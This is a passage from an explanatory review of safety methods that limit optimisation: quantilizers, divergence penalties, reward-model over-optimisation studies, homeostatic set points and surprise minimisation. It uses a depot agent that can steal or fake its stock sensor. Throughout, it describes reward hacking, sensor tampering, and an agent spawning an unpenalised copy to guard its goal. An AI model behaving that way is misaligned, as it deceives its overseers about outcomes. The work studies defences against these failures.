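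$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\lambda u(a)}}{Z}$$

Each plan starts with its base probability, which the agent multiplies by a factor that grows exponentially with the payoff. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a weight of 0.001, the depot agent's odds look like this:

| Plan | Base probability | Factor | New probability | Factor, payoff capped at 100 | New probability, capped |
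|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 20% | 1.00 | 0.09% | 1.00 | 18.8% |
| B | 50% | 1.06 | 0.24% | 1.06 | 50.0% |
| C | 29% | 1.11 | 0.14% | 1.11 | 30.2% |
| D | 1% | 22,026 | 99.5% | 1.11 | 1.0% |

The mean true value is −995 without the cap and 46.7 with it, which is slightly better than the manager's. The owners could then raise the weight. The capped agent does best at a weight of about 0.04, where its mean true value is 54.8. Plan D's probability doesn't exceed one in 30 at any weight, because plans C and D always get the same factor.

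Without the cap, no weight helps. Even a weight of 0.0001 raises plan D's probability to 2.7 per cent and lowers the mean true value to 28.7, and larger weights give worse results.

The penalty fails because it grows with the logarithm of how much more likely an action becomes, while the gain grows with the payoff itself. Raising the chance of theft from 1 per cent to 99.5 per cent adds a penalty of only 4.6 nats, and at this weight the theft is worth 10. If the manager stole a tenth as often, the penalty would rise by only 2.3 nats.

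A quantilizer does not have this weakness. If the reference takes an action one time in a billion, a policy that takes it 1 per cent of the time has made it ten million times as likely, with a divergence of only about 0.15 nats. A quantilizer whose divergence can never exceed 0.15 nats has a $q$ of 0.86, so it could make the action at most 1.16 times as likely.

### When a few errors are enormous

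Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a theorem about this weakness. They write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. The result depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks at least exponentially as $x$ grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so a few very large values can dominate an average.

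If the proxy payoff is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target average payoff and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. Such a policy raises the total probability of all outcomes with a payoff above some threshold $t$ to $c/t$, so that these outcomes add at least about $c$ to the average payoff. The next table shows the KL divergence this requires for $c = 100$, first when the base policy's chance of exceeding $t$ is $t^{-3}$, which is heavy-tailed, and then when it is $e^{-t}$.

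| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.7 nats | 99.7 nats |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.22 nats | 99.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.003 nats | 100 nats |

If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, the agent can raise its average proxy score by the same amount with almost no divergence penalty by seeking rarer and larger errors. It behaves normally 99.99 per cent of the time, so the true value hardly changes while the proxy score rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although in their model the result is no worse than not optimising. It would be catastrophic in the ordinary sense only if the rare outcomes were themselves very harmful, like plan D.

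The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that in practice the reward and the divergence would more likely both grow large, in which case the true value might also grow. They also prove that when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty can raise the true value without limit.

Heavy-tailed errors can also be a problem for quantilizers. In a second model, Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that picks at random among outcomes with a proxy value above a threshold, which is roughly what a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent and have a heavy enough tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to the base's, since nearly all the outcomes above the threshold have a huge error. The quantilizer's limit on harm still holds, but the quantilizer is no longer useful.

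To test which case applies to language models, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings, and used one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one of the three tests was ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best string from this search 1 per cent of the time would need about 13 nats of divergence to raise its average score by only about 0.02.

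So heavy tails probably do not explain the failures that developers have already seen in this kind of training. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the proxy's errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a bell curve and the proxy errs only on middling responses. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, pushing the proxy score very high selects middling responses, because only they can have a large error.

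Bounding the reward, as the depot's cap does, removes its heavy tail, but this is the wrong solution if the true value is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, which has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### A penalty that grows faster

Another remedy is to change the measure of divergence. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the chi-squared divergence:

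$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a)-\pi_0(a))^2}{\pi_0(a)}$$

Raising a one-in-a-billion action to 1 per cent, which costs 0.15 nats of KL divergence, gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

They start from a proxy that has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward under the reference policy. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy. The correlation also determines how much to distrust the proxy. Measured in standard deviations, the proxy is $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a part uncorrelated with it. A policy at a given chi-squared divergence can shift the average of the uncorrelated part by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. If the proxy rises by more than $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, that part cannot explain the whole rise, so the true reward must have risen too. At a divergence of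 1, the proxy must gain more than 0.87 standard deviations to guarantee this if $r$ is 0.5, but only 0.44 if $r$ is 0.9. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, accordingly gives the strength of the penalty as $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare occupancy measures, which record how often the agent is in each situation and what it does there. Developers usually compare the odds of each action in each situation. A single unusual click might give the depot agent control of a supplier's account, after which it could behave just as a manager with that account would. A penalty on actions would count only that click, while a penalty on occupancy would keep growing for as long as the agent stayed in a situation no manager has been in.

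In each of several environments known for reward hacking, agents trained with an occupancy penalty earned more true reward than agents trained with an action penalty. The chi-squared version was also less sensitive to penalty strength than the KL version, and often led to higher true reward.

The guarantee depends on knowing the correlation, which rare events can change completely. In the depot, the correlation between sensor payoff and true value under the manager's policy is −0.95, so the method would reject the sensor. Capping the payoff at 100 raises the correlation to +0.17. But an auditor who watched the manager for 50 days would have a 60 per cent chance of seeing no theft, and in that case would estimate the correlation at about 0.99.

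### Closeness to a learned imitator

In practice, the base distribution usually comes from a model of human behaviour rather than from humans directly. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model, such as a language model trained on human writing. The KL penalty in language-model training likewise measures distance from an earlier version of the model. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from, and it is not obvious that a learned model can be trusted in this role.

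*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) explains how such a model can undermine the penalty. If a person would never tamper with a sensor, any policy that might tamper has an infinite KL divergence from that person's behaviour. But a careful model that learns from the person's record can't rule tampering out. After 1,000 days without tampering, a standard estimation rule puts the chance of it on the next day at one in 1,002, so tampering every time adds a divergence of only 6.9 nats. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the depot agent would choose plan D about 95 per cent of the time. The record would have to cover roughly a million days before the penalty worked.

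Better statistics would not solve this, because the uncertainty is reasonable. It is also greatest in unfamiliar situations, which a capable agent can seek out. Cohen and colleagues want to replace the ordinary penalty, which they sum up as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do", with "Don't do anything I might never do".

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It considers every model of the person that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person for help. If it keeps enough models, any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the person. Somebody has to stay available to answer, perhaps indefinitely, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge may be a serious drawback.

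### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting optimisation can make an agent safe without making it useless. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that gently maximises a fixed proxy. It complements their theorem on catastrophe, which concerned an agent that maximises the proxy fully.

The baseline is again the contemporary value $V_0$, the most that an uninformed policy can achieve on average. The agent starts with an equal chance of following each policy that achieves $V_0$ on average, then maximises the proxy with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$. By the theorem, for any information budget, however few bits, there is a proxy within the budget and a weight above zero for which the average true reward exceeds $V_0$.

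The main condition is that the tied policies must have some chance of differing in value once the true environment and preferences are known. If every uninformed policy were equally good in every case, using the proxy to choose between them would make no difference.

The proof uses a proxy made by scaling down the true reward and adding random noise. Scaling the reward down further can bring the information within any budget. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the true reward at first grows at a rate proportional to how much the tied policies vary in true value. That rate is positive whenever the condition holds, so a small enough increase in $\lambda$ is guaranteed to raise the true reward, but a larger one is not. If all policies look equally good in advance, which Marklund and colleagues think is typical, a very large $\lambda$ brings back the unrestricted maximiser.

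The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because it shows only that a suitable proxy exists, not that the designer's proxy is suitable. The proof also uses noise that is unrelated to the true reward, whereas the depot's sensor is most wrong where the true value is lowest. This is why no weight on the uncapped reading improved on the manager. Capping the reading produced the Goldilocks pattern, with the best results at a moderate weight, but the theorem gives no method for finding that weight.

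### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers have measured where the best point lies for language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human judges by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treating its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

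They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

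The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the score improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, for example, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at a divergence of 6.25 nats, and the gain has disappeared by 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

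Over-optimisation was less severe with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more data. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making the language model larger did not make over-optimisation worse, and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty itself and found that, for a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. The penalty kept the model from drifting further, so it had the same effect as early stopping (ending training sooner). They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, a penalty does not make an agent's departures from the base any better, and the developer still has to decide how much divergence to allow.

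Over-optimisation also occurs in newer methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between responses, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods well when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

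How far is too far depends on how much the developer knows about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$ nats:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ reaches the logarithm, the data cannot support any further gain from more divergence. With 300,000 comparisons and a $p$ of 0.01, this limit is 8.7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to 11 nats but increase the maximum gain by only 12 per cent.

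Their experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. The scores of a reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the true reward, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, the researchers found the highest true reward that best-of-$n$ sampling could reach with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, the predicted growth with $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 57.1 per cent for growth in proportion to $M$. Growth with $\ln M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns to extra data diminish very quickly.

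This is the best available guide to setting a divergence budget, but Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy, and no human judged the results. Their theory also assumes that each response's reward is drawn independently from a bell curve, so it doesn't account for a response like plan D, which scores very highly and does enormous damage.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) questions whether optimising less is worthwhile, because it holds back an agent's good plans along with its bad ones. The depot example shows this loss, since the best quantilizer adds 11.5 points to the manager's 46.1, while plan C is worth 90. The paper finds it more promising to shorten the agent's horizon by training it only on outcomes within a limited time and on people's approval of its steps. It cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues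 in which language-model agents trained this way avoided reward hacks that take several steps to set up, including in a task where the agent wrote the tests for its own code.

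## Set points and balanced needs: homeostatic rewards

Homeostatic rewards change what the agent is rewarded for, and they don't need the trusted record of human behaviour that quantilizers and divergence penalties rely on. Each quantity has a set point, a target value that the agent can miss by having too little or too much, and the agent earns reward by moving the quantity toward it.

### Reward as a fall in drive

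Keramati and Gutkin describe an animal's internal state $H$ as a list of levels $h_i$, such as blood glucose and body temperature, each with a set point $h_i^*$. Drive measures how far the whole state is from its set points:

$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i} |h_i^* - h_i|^n}$$

The numbers $n$ and $m$ control how steeply drive rises with distance. If an outcome changes the levels by $K$, its reward is the fall in drive:

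$$r(H, K) = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

For a single quantity with $n = 2$ and $m = 1$, drive is the squared distance from the set point. Suppose the depot holds 90 units and its set point is 100.

| Units added | New level | New drive | Reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 110 | 100 | 0 |
| 40 | 130 | 900 | −800 |

The agent still maximises its payoff, but that payoff peaks at 10 extra units and turns negative beyond 20. If the depot held only 50 units, adding 10 would give a payoff of 900.

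The payoff now ranks the four plans from the original depot table sensibly. If the depot starts empty and the set point is 100, doing nothing scores 0, the ordinary order scores 8,400 and the careful order scores 10,000. The theft, which displays 10,000 units, scores about −98 million. An agent that maximises this payoff picks the careful order, which is also best for the owners.

Penalising squared distance from the set point also discourages gambling, because the average penalty equals the squared distance of the average level from the set point plus the variance. Doing nothing 99 per cent of the time and stealing otherwise satisfied the target range, but now has an expected payoff of about −980,000. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals also learned to prefer a steady food source to a variable one with the same average.

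All of this requires a two-sided drive, which counts excess as well as shortfall. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) distinguishes such a drive from one that counts only shortfalls, under which a sated agent would have no reason to return to the threshold of hunger. In the depot, a one-sided drive would give a reward of 100 for adding 10, 20 or 40 units. This is equivalent to a cap, so the careful order would again tie with the theft.

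### Paying for changes in drive

The reward depends on changes in drive, so rises and falls cancel out. An agent that lets its stock run down and then refills it gains no reward overall. If a designer rewarded falls in drive without penalising rises, the agent could gain reward by creating needs and then relieving them.

Because of this cancelling, undiscounted rewards don't penalise an agent for straying from its target if it later returns. Suppose one agent takes the depot from 90 units to the target of 100 and keeps it there for two more steps, while another takes it from 90 to 150, then to 50, then to 100. Without discounting, both earn 100, although the second agent spent two steps 50 units from the target. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first agent still earns 100, but the second agent's total is -375.

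Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result. For any route that ends at the set point,

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

The starting drive $D(H_0)$ is fixed, so whenever $\gamma$ is below 1, the policy that maximises discounted reward also minimises discounted deviation. They suggest this may be why animals discount future rewards at all.

The equivalence holds only if all of the agent's reward comes from the drive. Suppose the depot agent also earns points for a task, and can earn them faster by keeping the stock 10 units away from its set point. It loses 100 points once when it moves the stock there, and loses nothing more by keeping it there. With a discount factor of 0.99, one extra point per step is worth 100 points in total, so if the deviation earns more than one extra point per step, the agent does better by maintaining it for ever.

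*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) gives a different formula for agents with both kinds of goal. The formula subtracts a penalty from the task reward whenever internal variables such as energy, heat and motor strain leave their preferred ranges. If the depot agent lost points equal to its squared distance at every step, the task would have to bring in 100 extra points per step to justify the same deviation. A designer who wants the agent to stay near its set point despite a competing task should therefore penalise the deviation itself rather than changes in it.

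### Several needs at once

When an agent has several needs, a squared drive gives the most reward for progress on the most urgent one. If stock is 10 units from its set point and maintenance is 2 units from its own, moving stock one unit closer gives a reward of 19, compared with 3 for maintenance.

Other choices of $n$ and $m$ make the needs interfere with each other. If $n$ is 4 and $m$ is 2, correcting a 10-unit shortage gives a reward of 100 when nothing else is wrong, but only about 12 when another need is 20 units from its set point. Keramati and Gutkin chose this kind of curve because animals behave this way. Hunger, for instance, suppresses sexual behaviour. This could help in an artificial agent, because a severe safety problem would reduce the reward for working on its task, but it could also do harm if a severe shortfall in the task reduced the reward for fixing a moderate safety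 problem.

Many goals have no natural set point. A business, for example, can usually use more money. The simplest way to combine such goals is to add them up. Suppose an agent has 10 units of gold and 10 of silver, and can collect 10 more in any mix. The sum is 30 whichever mix it chooses, so if gold is even slightly easier to collect, the agent will collect only gold.

A concave payoff, which rises more slowly the more the agent already has, changes this. If the payoff is the sum of the natural logarithms of the totals, splitting the new units equally gives $\ln 15 + \ln 15 = 5.42$, while putting them all into gold gives $\ln 20 + \ln 10 = 5.30$. The equal split now scores slightly higher, and the difference grows as the alternative becomes more uneven.

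In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, independent researcher Pihlakas (2024) argues that agents need set points for biological and safety goals and diminishing returns for open-ended goals such as profit. Safety goals then work as soft constraints. The agent can trade small deviations against other goals, but the penalty for large ones quickly becomes too great. Pihlakas also expects bounded goals to lower the stakes of each decision and so weaken Goodhart's law, since the agent has no reason to push any single measure without limit.

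Pihlakas had worked on such payoffs earlier with Benjamin Smith and Robert Klassert. A maximin rule judges each option only by the goal it serves worst. Their "soft maximin" gives that goal the most weight but still counts the others. In their most successful version, the agent adds up a transformed score for each goal:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

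A gain of 3 counts as 1.4 and a loss of 3 as −19.1. To make up for that loss, the agent would need a gain of nearly 200 million on another goal.

They tested the soft-maximin agent in four small grid worlds. In one, the agent delivers bottles, may drop some on the way, and loses points for any left on the ground. They compared it with an agent that prioritised safety up to a fixed threshold and only then counted deliveries. The two agents ended up performing equally well in three of the four worlds, but where dropped bottles broke permanently, the soft-maximin agent made fewer mistakes while learning. The threshold agent sometimes stopped moving while carrying two bottles, because every step risked a drop. In the fourth world, a box-pushing puzzle, the soft-maximin agent did worse.

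In another world, which tested balance, the agent had to keep up its food and drink and could also collect gold. When the researchers raised the value of gold to 16 times its original level, the soft-maximin agent spent 258 of its last 5,000 steps collecting gold and did slightly worse on food and drink. An agent whose payoff from gains levelled off completely spent 40 steps collecting gold. These worlds have only a handful of squares, so the results mostly show that the curves work as intended.

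One of their versions squared each safety violation and did worse than plain addition. This failure bears on the choice between levels and changes, because the formula needed the current size of the violation and the test worlds supplied the change in size instead.

### Whether conflicting goals and diminishing returns are enough

Diminishing returns alone never give an agent a reason to stop, since the ten-thousandth unit still adds a little. Will Petillo, in an online exchange with Jobst Heitzig of the SatisfIA project, proposed combining diminishing returns with conflicting goals. An agent whose goals only conflict can work out which one yields the most reward and drop the rest, but if returns also diminish, each goal becomes less attractive as the agent achieves it, until the goals balance. The result would look like satisficing without needing an aspiration level.

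Petillo listed several conditions. The conflict between the agent's goals has to cover everything it values, with no hidden way to satisfy all of them at once. The balance has to be one people can live with and has to hold as the agent and its surroundings change.

Heitzig replied that the agent may still sacrifice whatever its goals leave out, and pointed to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. In their example of a recommendation system, revenue and engagement compete for users' attention. If a designer gives both goals diminishing returns by using the sum of their logarithms as the proxy, the system balances them by raising each to 7.07, but drives content diversity and community well-being to zero. True utility is 14.1, as low as with the original proxy.

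Set points do better here. If the targets are 5 for revenue and 5 for engagement, the system needs only half of the available budget. If it moves attention evenly from its starting position until it reaches those targets, diversity and well-being are left at 5 each, and true utility is 20, the highest possible. Heitzig made the same point about a modest satisficing goal. The protection is only partial, because nothing in the payoff stops the system from wasting the other half of the budget, which would reduce true utility to 10.

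Heitzig is right about the main point, though Petillo's recipe is still useful against neglect of a goal that designers did include.

One response to Heitzig's objection is to give the agent a need that represents someone else's welfare. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) studies pairs of agents whose internal states are linked. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move and depends on its partner for food, and the episode ends if either agent's energy drops below −1. The agents can also learn to infer a partner's hidden state from its outward expressions. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) review this line of work in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* and report that tracking another agent's drives may lead to helpful behaviour. This approach protects only those the designer included in the model, which may leave out suppliers or neighbours.

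### What homeostatic learners have managed

Researchers have trained homeostatic agents on increasingly difficult tasks. Yoshida and colleagues describe agents that take camera images as input, control continuous movements and, in one case, run on a real robot. In some simulations, agents learned to move their whole bodies because they had to reach food, without any reward for walking.

Competing needs make learning harder. In the grid world of *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), an agent that stays where one resource is plentiful brings that resource to its set point while the others run down. Yoshida and colleagues highlight related work by Dulberg and colleagues, who gave each need its own learner and had the learners compete to choose the next action. This design was more efficient in complex environments.

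Keramati and Gutkin also tested whether an agent could learn to avoid extreme states without first visiting them. Their agent started 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge, and could move its level up or down one unit at a time. In a million trials, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units.

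The small steps explain much of this. An untrained agent choosing at random has to make the same choice many times in a row to get far from its starting point, and each step away brings a penalty that makes the next less likely. The depot agent lacks this protection because a single theft moves its reading by 10,000.

Homeostatic agents can also move away from a set point on purpose. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a cue before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, and when the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to warm up in advance, and a simulated agent learned to do the same. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, in which the body lets its temperature rise to fight an infection.

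Such detours are good regulation, but they make runaway behaviour harder to detect. Ten steps at a drive of 100 add up to 1,000, whereas one step at 400 followed by nine at zero adds up to 400, so the agent takes the second route. An observer who saw drive jump from 100 to 400 might think the agent had lost control. The agent would take this route even if the jump harmed somebody, unless its drive included that harm.

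### Standard learning algorithms on homeostasis tasks

Pihlakas's benchmarks test whether ordinary reinforcement learners can handle goals with an upper limit. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid. In the simplest task, more food is always better. In the homeostasis tasks, the agent sees its own food or drink level and loses points when the level is too low or too high. Some versions add gold and silver, which have no upper limit.

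Pihlakas tested three common algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, each with three network designs. Every combination had 100 trials of about a million training steps, followed by 100 test episodes of 400 steps. The layout changed between episodes in one condition and stayed fixed in the other. For comparison, one agent moved at random and another followed hand-written rules. The scores below are averages, and the trained columns show the best of the nine combinations.

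| Task | Random | Best trained, varied layout | Best trained, fixed layout | Hand-written rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Food, no upper limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.75 | 19.90 |
| Food within limits | −90.75 | −90.68 | −72.91 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink within limits | −181.76 | −182.10 | −169.57 | 16.12 |
| The same, plus gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −164.60 | 16.73 |
| The same, plus gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −166.37 | 16.82 |

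When food had no upper limit, DQN nearly matched the hand-written rules. When food had to stay within limits, no algorithm did clearly better than random movement in varied layouts, and the best result in a fixed layout was far below that of the rules. The rules' success shows that the tasks are easy to solve, so the poor results come from the learning algorithms or their training.

At least some of the agents probably failed to learn to regulate anything, rather than eating without stopping as maximisers would. In fixed layouts, two versions of A2C scored exactly −92.75 on the food task, and all three scored exactly −185.50, twice as much, when drink was added. An agent that never ate or drank would run down both levels at the same rate and so incur two equal penalties. Overeating would be unlikely to do this, because an agent can't stand on food and water at the same time.

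The benchmarks therefore show that putting limits into the reward is not enough to make an agent stay within them. Other researchers have trained homeostatic agents successfully, so homeostatic goals can be learned. The form of the reward may explain part of the difference. An agent rewarded for each fall in drive gets a reward as soon as a meal reduces its hunger, while an agent penalised for being outside the limits may keep receiving the penalty for many steps after it starts to do the right thing.

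Averages can also hide rare failures. Pihlakas saw cases in which DQN performed notably well in 95 per cent of trials and failed badly in the other 5 per cent. Someone who trained and tested only one agent could easily miss this. Pihlakas has since tested language models on similar tasks and found different kinds of failure.

### Misreading and faking the level

A homeostatic agent regulates what it senses. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an animal can't wait for digestion to find out how much a meal has helped, so it estimates the effect from taste and smell. The proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable holds only if these estimates are right on average. Animals seek saccharin, which has no calories, because its taste leads them to expect some.

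To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus $T$ to the reward for each portion of very tasty food. With squared distance, the agent behaves as though its set point had moved from $h^*$ to

$$h^* + \frac{T}{2K}$$

where $K$ is how much one portion raises the level. Suppose a supplier's rebate gives the depot agent a bonus of 100 points per order. If each order brings 10 units, the effective set point rises from 100 to 105. If each order brings one unit, it rises to 150. A small, frequent bonus can thus push a homeostatic agent well past its target. In their simulations, agents that started 50 units short settled above the set point when the food was tasty, and at the set point when it wasn't.

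The same formula describes an agent whose sensor reads too low by $T/2K$. If the depot's sensor fails to count 20 units, the agent will hold 120 and receive the maximum reward.

A set point is as vulnerable to deliberate tampering as a target range. If an agent fixed the display at 100, it would have no drive left even when the depot was empty, and the owners might take longer to notice than if the display showed 10,000.

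Pihlakas argues that agents should not be able to game the benchmarks, because the scoring combines several concave goals. That is reasonable for a grid world where the agent has no access to the scoring. Where an agent does have access, having several needs helps only if their sensors are hard to fake together. For example, an agent that controls the depot's computer can set every display to its target as easily as it can set one.

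### Holding a noisy quantity steady

Few real quantities stay where an agent puts them, so *Interoceptive machine framework* adds a random disturbance to each internal variable at every step. Suppose customers' orders move the depot's stock by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 units. Even an agent that aims perfectly will have an average squared distance of 25 from the set point. Halving the standard deviation would reduce this to 6.25, so the agent has a reason to interfere with the customers.

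If its objective does not penalise effort, a homeostatic agent may keep removing sources of disturbance, just as Bostrom's agent keeps recounting its paperclips to check the total.

A tolerance around the set point removes most of this incentive. If the agent receives no penalty between 90 and 110 units, and a penalty equal to the squared excess outside that range, the average penalty falls from 25 to about 0.3, assuming the disturbances are normally distributed. A small penalty on effort is then enough to make further control unattractive. A wider tolerance would weaken the incentive more, but it would also let the stock drift further from the set point.

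A penalty on effort can fail if the agent delegates its work, a problem Armstrong's satisficer also had. One critic of Pihlakas's proposal imagined an agent whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips and which incurs a small penalty for every action. It could copy itself, remove the penalty from the copy, and let the copy build a fortress around the paperclips. Pihlakas answered that the main agent should remain responsible for whatever its copy does, and that a fortress would harm its other goals. This answer works only for harm that the other goals measure. Pihlakas accepts that making successors safe needs a separate solution, and considers homeostasis necessary for safety but not sufficient.

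### Choosing the set point

A homeostatic agent pursues whatever target it is given, even a bad one. If the owners type 10,000 instead of 100, the theft becomes the highest-scoring plan in the table. Starting from an empty depot, it earns 100 million points, compared with about 2 million for the careful order. Even targets that don't look extreme can be harmful. In the recommendation example, set points of 7.07 for revenue and engagement would reproduce the full harm of maximising the proxy.

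Targets may also conflict. Suppose the owners want 100 units in stock and monthly spending of 50 euros, but each unit must be replaced every month at a cost of one euro. An agent that minimises the sum of squared distances from the two targets would stock 75 units and spend 75 euros, missing each target by 25. Because it would always miss both targets, it would have an incentive to adopt any scheme for getting parts without paying.

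A moving set point can cause escalation. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that drug tolerance might come from a set point that rises with experience, so that the same dose is no longer enough. Yoshida and colleagues describe a later model of cocaine addiction, based on this kind of adjustment, in which drug intake escalates and relapses depend on the dose. If the depot's set point rose by 5 per cent after every refill, it would be more than four times as high after 30 refills. The agent would be correcting a modest shortage each time, but its orders would keep growing.

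## Minimising surprise and change

Someone has to choose each set point, and they may choose badly. Other stability objectives need no exact target, but they differ in what they mean by "stable". A surprise-minimising agent tries to make its experience predictable. An agent penalised for change tries to leave the world much as it would have been without the agent. An agent with a safe region can act freely as long as certain quantities stay within bounds.

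These aims can conflict. If the depot agent emptied the shelves and locked the door, its readings would become perfectly predictable. But locking out the customers would be a large change, and zero stock would be outside any sensible range.

### Rewarding predictable experience

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents without any task reward. Their method, surprise minimising reinforcement learning, repeats a short loop. The agent keeps a statistical model $p_\theta$ of the states it has seen so far in the current episode. It acts, observes a new state $s_t$, and receives the reward

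$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

The agent earns more reward for reaching states that are likely under its model of the states visited so far. It then refits the model to include the new state and acts again. Its policy also takes the model's parameters and the number of steps so far as inputs, because the same state can be unlikely early in an episode and likely later.

Suppose the depot agent sits by an open door and sees one of eight equally likely scenes at each step. A model that has learned this gives each scene a probability of 1/8, so the agent earns −3 bits per step. With the door shut, there are only two equally likely scenes, and the agent earns −1 bit per step. Over 100 steps, the agent earns 200 bits more with the door shut.

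The gain grows gradually because the model's records still include the earlier scenes. If the agent spends 80 steps with the door open and 80 with it shut, the two remaining scenes each make up 50 of the 160 records, and the reward has risen only to about −1.7 bits. The longer the agent keeps the door shut, the more familiar the closed room becomes and the more reward the agent would lose by opening the door.

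Berseth and colleagues tested the method in games and robot simulations where things go wrong unless the agent acts.

| Environment | Source of disturbance | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | random blocks fill the board | to clear rows, with near-perfect play |
| Two Doom games | enemies throw fireballs | to dodge them |
| Haunted house | enemies chase the agent | to find a safe room, given an added exploration bonus |
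| Humanoid near a cliff | it starts out sliding towards the edge | to brace against the ground |
| Humanoid on a treadmill | the floor moves backwards | to jump forward |
| Humanoid on a pedestal | random pushes and thrown objects | to keep its balance |

In Tetris, the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward. Agents that sought novelty got worse at the game over time, because they built ever more varied piles of blocks. In the haunted house, the doors moved between episodes, so the agent had to accept more surprise while it searched in order to have less later.

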